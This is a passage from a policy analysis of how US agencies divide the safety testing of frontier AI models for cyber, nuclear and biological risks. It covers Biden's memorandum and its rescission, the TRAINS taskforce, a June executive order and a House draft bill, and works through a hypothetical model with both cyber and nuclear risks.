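| Start a pilot project with facilities for those tests | Energy | 21 July 2025 |
| Send the president a first annual report | The Center and Energy, separately | 21 July 2025 |

All these dates fell after Biden left office, so he could not hold anyone to them. Some duties were also weak. Energy only had to "seek to develop" its nuclear tests, and the Center's tests depended on companies' cooperation. The public record doesn't show whether the NSA and Energy met their deadlines, though the NNSA had already been working with Anthropic for six months.

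The arrangement for biology and chemistry was the least settled, because Biden asked three agencies for a plan without choosing which of them would run the classified tests. The agencies also had to make sure that nobody mistook the tests for weapons research, which could easily happen because the testers would be asking a model to help design a weapon.

The memorandum also required any agency that ran or paid for safety tests to give the Center the results within 30 days of finishing, subject to the usual secrecy rules. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm the public, the Center would tell the developer and pass on any recommendations. But neither the Center nor any of the other testers could stop a release.

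### What replaced it

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and "associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House complained that Biden's version had burdened AI adoption and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. Neither complaint has much to do with which agency tests what, so the division of tests seems to have disappeared because it was in the same document.

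The new memorandum mostly covers the government's own use of AI and is not addressed to the commerce secretary. It gives War, Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships, which may include joint red-teaming, with willing AI companies. Each can therefore approach a developer directly, and they have to coordinate with one another only "when practicable". The published text contains no replacement for Energy's duty to run nuclear tests or for the rule on sending results to the Center. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may fill some of these gaps.

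The Center still has its half of the old division of tests, because the Commerce Department repeated much of that half in Lutnick's statement of June 2025. Energy can also keep testing, because Trump did not change departments' legal powers. But no published presidential order now requires Energy to test models for nuclear risks or to tell the Center what it finds.

### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024, the Center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce to make Biden's division of the tests work. The Center chairs it. According to the announcement, which the Energy Department and NIST published, the first members included the NSA, the Defense Department's AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of Energy's national laboratories.

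Members of the taskforce were to lend experts and equipment, develop tests together and red-team models in joint exercises. This work was to cover critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities as well as the Center's usual subjects. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory sent Jessica Baweja, a research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024). Baweja expected the taskforce to let safety experts evaluate models before their release.

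TRAINS appears to have published no evaluations or testing methods under its own name. It may have done much classified work, but outsiders can judge its progress only by the number of agencies taking part. NIST updated its copy of the announcement on 4 May 2026 to say that participants came from more than 10 agencies, compared with six in the original subtitle. The comparison is rough because the subtitle counts the NSA separately from the Defense Department.

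A month after that update, Trump rescinded the memorandum that TRAINS had been set up to carry out. The members could continue by agreement, but no public document shows whether they have. An agency that stopped sending people would not be breaking any published rule.

### The June executive order

Trump's June executive order divides up only the work on cyber risks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August to design the classified tests and the voluntary framework for early access, according to the deadline calculated in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the Treasury would also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

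Before deciding which models the framework covers, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Commerce has a say in designing the process, but the director doesn't have to consult it about particular models. A draft from May would have given Commerce an even smaller role, with no place in the consultations, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That draft also allowed the government up to 90 days of early access instead of 30, while some in industry wanted 14.

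The order doesn't name Energy. If a new model could provide dangerous information about nuclear weapons but was only average at hacking, the framework would not provide for early access to it. The developer could still approach Energy or the Center on its own initiative.

### Shared testbeds in the House draft

*The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a draft bill, would put part of the division into law. It would give the energy secretary and the head of NIST a year to set up a joint programme of testbeds, which are facilities for running repeatable tests on AI systems. The programme's staff would have to design tests that need large, medium and small amounts of computing, presumably so that smaller organisations could run some of them.

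This is close to the joint programme in the U.S. Senate bill, but the House draft handles secrecy better because it would let all the programme's personnel see a company's confidential material. Energy's scientists could then read the results of tests in their own laboratories.

The draft would also require NIST to sign an agreement with Energy and reimburse it for any computers, testbeds or experts it provided. A laboratory is more likely to help if it doesn't lose money by doing so. If a laboratory assigned five scientists to a model for a month, at an assumed $400,000 a year each including overheads, the staff would cost about $170,000, not counting computing. Twenty such tests a year would cost about $3.3 million, which is a third of the Center's present appropriation but far less than the cost of building a secure laboratory.

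However, the draft authorizes no money for the testbeds. The $100 million a year is for the Center's own duties. The draft also lets the commerce secretary waive reimbursement if this helps Commerce carry out one of its missions, so Commerce could excuse itself from paying Energy. Under another clause, nothing in these provisions lets the commerce secretary use Energy's money. Lawyers could reconcile the two clauses by arguing that computer time isn't money, but a laboratory director might disagree because the laboratory would still have to pay for the electricity.

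The programme would belong to NIST and Energy, and the testbed provisions don't mention the Center. If the commerce secretary moved the Center out of NIST, as the draft allows, the Center would need its own arrangement to use the testbeds. NIST would have to report to Congress on the programme within a year of enactment. The deadline for setting up the programme is the same, so the report might contain little more than plans.

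According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026), many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get through committee or the House. Its drafters later split it up. The Senate's version has been a formal bill since February.

### A model with two risks

Suppose that a developer plans to release a model in 30 days. Its own staff discover that the model is very good at breaking into industrial control systems, and that it gives unusually precise answers about enriching uranium. Under Biden's rules, which were the most complete version of the division, the tests might have gone like this:

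1. On day 0 the developer tells the Center, which starts unclassified cyber tests. The Center's staff leave the enrichment answers alone, because Energy leads on nuclear risk and a correct answer might be secret.
2. The Center asks the NSA and the NNSA for help. The developer's agreement with the Center may not cover them, so lawyers have to settle who may hold a copy of the model and for how long. Engineers then install it on two classified networks. This takes two weeks.
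3. The NSA tests the model's hacking and the NNSA tests its nuclear knowledge. The NNSA has 30 days for its first evaluation, but they start only when it has the model at the right classification level, so it may finish on day 44.
4. The NNSA has another 30 days to share its results with the Center, which may therefore receive them on day 74.
5. The Center tells the developer as much as secrecy allows.

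The two weeks in step 2 are a guess, while the two 30-day limits come from the memorandum. The 30-day limits are maximums, and worried officials would probably call one another much sooner. But even if the NNSA shared its results as soon as it finished, they would arrive two weeks after the planned release. The developer might choose to wait, but none of the testers could require it to.

The agencies would also repeat some work, since both would have to get past the model's safeguards and write software that lets it use tools. Two independent attempts are a useful check, but the developer's engineers would have to answer many questions twice. If the engineers fixed a weakness that the NSA had reported, the NNSA could end up testing a version of the model that the developer no longer planned to release.

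Clearances could also keep the agencies from sharing results. A top secret clearance doesn't by itself give someone access to Restricted Data, so an NSA tester who noticed a worrying answer about centrifuges might have to pass it to Energy and never learn what Energy thought of it. The Center's staff would have to explain the findings to the developer, but might be unable to read either agency's full report. The NNSA's work with Anthropic shows that weapons scientists can write advice for people without clearances, but they did so after a year of testing.

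Nobody would clearly be responsible for the risk that a model's cyber and nuclear abilities create together. An attacker might use the model to sabotage machinery at an enrichment plant, as the Stuxnet worm did in Iran before its discovery in 2010. The NSA could find that the model was good but not exceptional at attacking control systems, while the NNSA found that it knew no weapons secrets. Each could reasonably report moderate concern. Someone would have to read both reports or plan a joint test to see the danger. TRAINS would be a good place to do that, since its first members included both the NSA and Energy's laboratories.

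Since June 2026 the developer has had less reason to start with the Center. Only the NSA's director can decide whether the early-access framework covers the model, and that decision depends on the model's hacking ability. The developer would have to raise the enrichment answers with Energy separately, or rely on the Center to do it. No published rule requires the NSA or Energy to tell the Center about their tests.

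### Compared with a merger

Moving the Center would remove only some of these handovers. In Energy, it would still need the NSA's knowledge of cyberattacks, and in War, it would still need Energy's nuclear scientists. Either move would leave the Center with one outside partner instead of two for this model, and might cost it staff and agreements with developers.

Dividing the tests among departments lets specialists stay in the jobs that keep their knowledge current. A nuclear scientist who tests an AI model for a month and then returns to weapons work will know more about weapons than one who transferred to a testing office five years ago. Dividing the tests also leaves copies of the findings in several departments, which would make it harder for one secretary to suppress them.

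But the Center would depend on other agencies' goodwill. The NSA must also monitor foreign networks and the weapons laboratories must maintain warheads, and neither loses much if the Center has to wait. Reimbursement would cover the scientists' time, but it wouldn't increase the number of scientists with the right clearances. A presidential order can set deadlines for helping, but Trump revoked Biden's in one sentence, less than 20 months after it was issued.

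A statute would be harder to undo. H.R. 9363 would require the Center's director to consult the other departments, but that duty would not oblige them to reply. Congress would also have to set a deadline for their replies and pay for their work.

Accountability is the best argument for a merger. If someone used a model in an attack, Congress could question the heads of the Center, the NSA and the NNSA, and all three might truthfully answer that their own tests had gone well. A merged evaluator would have one director to blame. Congress could get much the same result while keeping the tests divided if it required the Center's director to sign a single finding on each model by a fixed date, recording any agency that disagreed or had not replied. The director and a few staff would need clearances for every kind of test and a legal right to read the full reports. Arranging this would be much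 easier than moving the whole office.
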